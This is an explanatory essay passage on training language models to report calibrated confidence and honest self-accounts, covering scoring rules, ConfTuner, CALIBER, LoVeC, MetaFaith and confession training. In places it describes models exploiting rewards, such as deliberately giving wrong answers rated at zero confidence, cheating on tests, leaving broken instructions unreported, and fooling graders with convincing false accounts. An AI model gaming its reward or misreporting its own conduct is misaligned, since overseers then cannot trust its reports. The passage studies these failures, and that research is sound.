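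Other penalties that look just as reasonable encourage exaggeration. One is the distance between the stated figure and the outcome, which is 1 − p for a right answer and p for a wrong one. The expected penalty would then be η + p(1 − 2η). This is linear in p, so for any η above 0.5 the model would do best by stating 100 percent. The table shows the expected penalties for an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right.

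| Stated confidence | Brier penalty | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A language model writes a token instead of supplying a number directly, so the rule needs adapting. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this by looking at the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible percentage i from 0 to 100. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

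Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)².

This is the Brier penalty for each percentage, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. The model minimises the expected total by putting all its probability on the percentage nearest to η, which is 67 if η is two thirds. It can learn this figure from the pattern of right and wrong answers over many questions, without being told it.

Li and colleagues trained three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on four other sets, which cover trivia, school mathematics, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. The table shows calibration error before and after training.

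| Model | HotpotQA | Average of four new sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

The training also helped on the new questions, but the gains were smaller, and Qwen's calibration on school mathematics didn't change. The mathematics of the scoring guarantees only which behavior would earn the best possible score, not that a model will learn that behavior or that what it learns about one type of question will apply to another.

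A similar experiment in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 percent. The researchers examined the model's layers and argue that the signal behind the percentage existed before training, and that training mostly changed how the late layers converted it into a number.

### Separate targets before and after reasoning

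A percentage at the start of a reply and one at the end estimate different things, so they arguably need different training. The CALIBER method of Finlay and colleagues has a reasoning model state both. The model attempts each problem several times. Training moves the percentage given before the reasoning towards the share of attempts that succeeded, and the one given after the answer towards the result of that single attempt.

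The reward for an attempt is

c + f + [1 − (p₁ − s)²] + [1 − (p₂ − c)²],

where c is 1 if the answer is right, f is 1 if the reply has the required format, s is the share of attempts that were right, and p₁ and p₂ are the early and late figures. The first term is needed because a model with only the confidence rewards could do very well by giving wrong answers on purpose and rating them at zero.

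Finlay and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the late figure on those problems and on hard science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA).

| Test | Calibration error, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Calibration error, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.64 → 0.81 | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.61 → 0.80 |
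| GPQA | 0.42 → 0.09 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.03 | 0.63 → 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.28 → 0.08 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.30 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 0.72 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.40 | 0.58 → 0.67 |

These are large gains for models trained only on mathematics, and their mathematics accuracy was less than two points lower than with ordinary training. But on science questions, the smaller model only learned to state lower confidence and became no better at identifying which of its answers were wrong. On SimpleQA, where both models got about one answer in twenty right, their confidence was still off by 30 to 40 points on average.

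To test whether the matching of targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues also trained models with the two targets swapped. On mathematics, the smaller model did about as well this way. On the other three sets, swapping increased the calibration error of both models.

### Training that never practises doubt

Cacioli's study shows how this kind of training can fail. He registered the plan and the criteria for success in advance, which makes it harder to present a failure as a success. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question set the target confidence, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. He then trained the model to give its most frequent answer along with that percentage, using only the 1,107 questions where that answer was correct to avoid teaching it falsehoods.

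The training lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy by 7.6 points, so the plan called for him to stop. The filter had removed nearly all the questions that the model always got wrong, so almost every remaining example had a target near 95 percent. That left the model almost no examples from which to learn when to give a low figure.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, an experiment outside the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same percentages in random order scored 0.501, so practice with the format alone doesn't explain the gain. But the model nearly always stated either 5 or 95 percent. It was right in 22 percent of the cases where it stated 5 percent and 77 percent of those where it stated 95. Its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points, perhaps because it had practised its own wrong answers. On MMLU, which wasn't in the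 training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

Reinforcement learning can run into the same problem without any filter, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* explains. A model learns only from the figures it actually tries, and the three reasoning models in that study gave figures below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their replies. The strength of the push on any figure i is

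πᵢ(uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states that figure, uᵢ is the expected reward for it and J is the average reward. If the model states 40 percent once in a thousand replies, the push towards 40 is tiny even when 40 is the right figure.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a Brier reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model moved between a few high confidence values instead of learning to give lower confidence to particular answers. To fix this, they added a round of training on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale before starting reinforcement learning. This improved both measures with five training methods. Finlay and colleagues' models learned to discriminate better without this step, so the problem isn't inevitable. But their early confidence values also collapsed to a handful until they trained those values first.

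### A score for every sentence

One percentage for a whole letter can't show Anna which sentence to doubt. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of longer factual texts about people, places and other subjects. During training, a language model scored each sentence's factuality against web pages or similar evidence. The reward was highest when the two scores matched, and it penalized confident mistakes especially heavily.

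The table shows, for Llama 3 8B, how closely the ranking of sentences by confidence matched their ranking by factuality, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The middle row is a comparison method that measures confidence by generating many replies and checking how well they agree.

| Method | Training subjects | Biographies | Other new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
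| Comparing many replies | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Trained scores | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The trained scores were at least as good as those from comparing many replies, and in a test with a Gemma model they took about a twentieth of the time. The trained models did nearly as well when they scored a finished text instead of one they were writing. They may therefore be judging each sentence against general knowledge, without any memory of writing it.

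A score like this would be useful for the claim in Anna's letter that the drip is getting faster. A well-trained model might give that claim 2 out of 10, because it isn't in her prompt. But Zhang and colleagues trained their models on facts about public subjects, and no web page describes Anna's tap. They limited the method to factuality because others can check it objectively, unlike creativity or coherence, and they leave creative writing to future research.

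### Accuracy or the model's own uncertainty?

All these methods aim to match the model's stated confidence to its accuracy. A different aim is to match it to the model's own uncertainty. Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord has to make a repair, and the correct answer is 28 days. If the model answers "14 days" every time it is asked, stating that answer without hedging accurately expresses its lack of doubt, even though the answer is wrong. If it answers "14 days" half the time and "28 days" the other half, stating either answer without hedging hides its uncertainty, even when that answer is right.

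Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call this second aim faithful calibration. They split a reply into N separate claims and calculate

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |d − k|,

where d is how decisively the reply states a claim, as judged by another language model, and k is how consistent the claim is with 20 other replies to the same question. A score of 1 means that the wording always matches the consistency. A score of 0.5 is less impressive than it looks, since *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) notes that a model would get it if the two were unrelated.

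In one study, the 16 models tested mostly failed to match their wording to their uncertainty. Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy could even make the mismatch worse. Instructing the models to reflect on their confidence and express it in the answer improved the match between wording and uncertainty by up to 61 percent. Human judges preferred the resulting replies in 83 percent of comparisons with replies from a simple request to express uncertainty.

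In June 2026 much the same team turned to training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), the model gives each sentence a confidence score and then predicts how faithful those scores are. If g is the true share of sentences with faithful scores and h is the model's prediction, then

Z = 1 − (h − g)²

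measures how well it judged itself. When a reply's scores are more faithful than average, the training multiplies that part of its reward by 1 + Z. Good self-judgment therefore strengthens the lesson from a good reply, but can't rescue a bad one. The method improved results by up to 63 percent over ordinary reinforcement learning and preserved accuracy. Both headline figures are best cases, so typical gains are smaller.

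"Faithful" here means only that a reply's confidence agrees with the model's other replies, whereas in research on stated reasons it means that the reply names what caused it. Neither study measures uncertainty from the model's hidden states. For Anna, confidence that matches accuracy is usually more useful, because a model that confidently gives the same wrong repair deadline every time would get a perfect score for faithfulness while misleading her.

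### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

Training can also target what a model says about its own conduct. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, when asked, writes a report after its normal answer. The report lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow and says whether it followed them. A grader rewards the report only for honesty, and the report doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Without this separation, a model that admitted to cheating would get less reward for its answer, and training would teach it not to admit it.

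OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke faults such as invented facts, broken instructions and cheating on tests. The model often reported its faults, and training made its reports modestly more honest. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to report it in 4.4 percent of all cases. Because that total includes cases where the model behaved well, the share of faults it failed to report was higher. Many faults seem to have gone unreported because the model failed to detect them, a problem that rewarding honesty does little to fix.

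The method also assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the grader. This is plausible when the fault is obvious, because a model that lied would have to explain away evidence the grader can see. It is less certain when the grader can't tell what happened, because a convincing false story would earn the same reward as a true one.

A confession about Anna's letter could usefully list two details she never mentioned, the drip getting faster and her being at home in the evenings. A grader could confirm that both were missing by reading her prompt.

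### What the reward has to be checked against

Each of these methods depends on something outside the self-report that lets the trainers tell true reports from false ones often enough to reward the true ones. ConfTuner and CALIBER use answer keys, LoVeC uses evidence about each sentence, the faithful-calibration methods use the model's other replies, and confession training uses instructions and a record of what the model did. The self-prediction training of Binder and colleagues used the model's real replies.

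The Brier score needs only an outcome that either happens or doesn't, so trainers could use it for confidence in a piece of writing, even though writing has no single right answer. They could have a model write thousands of letters, state the probability that a blind grader will give each at least 7 out of 10, and set y to 1 for every letter that does. The result would be only as good as the graders, and the model might learn their habits along with their standards.

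A model's account of how it wrote a text is much harder to check. To reward or punish the claim that the letter opens with the fault "because a busy landlord pays most attention to the first line", a trainer would have to know why it opens that way, which the letter doesn't show. Tracing the causes inside the model takes hours even for a short prompt. If people rated the explanations instead, training would reward the ones that sounded most convincing, and the model would get better at giving plausible accounts, whether or not they were accurate.

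Some parts of a model's account of its writing can be checked. If the model mentions "my first draft", a program could search the chain of thought for a draft and penalise the claim if there is none. Trainers could also plant causes such as "I work for a law firm" in thousands of prompts and reward accounts that mention them when they affected the text. Plunkett and colleagues used a similar method to train models on invented preferences, and the models' reports about other preferences improved too. But the invented preferences were five numbers that the researchers had chosen. An ordinary letter has many causes that nobody planted, and trainers could not confirm that honesty about the planted causes had carried over to the others.
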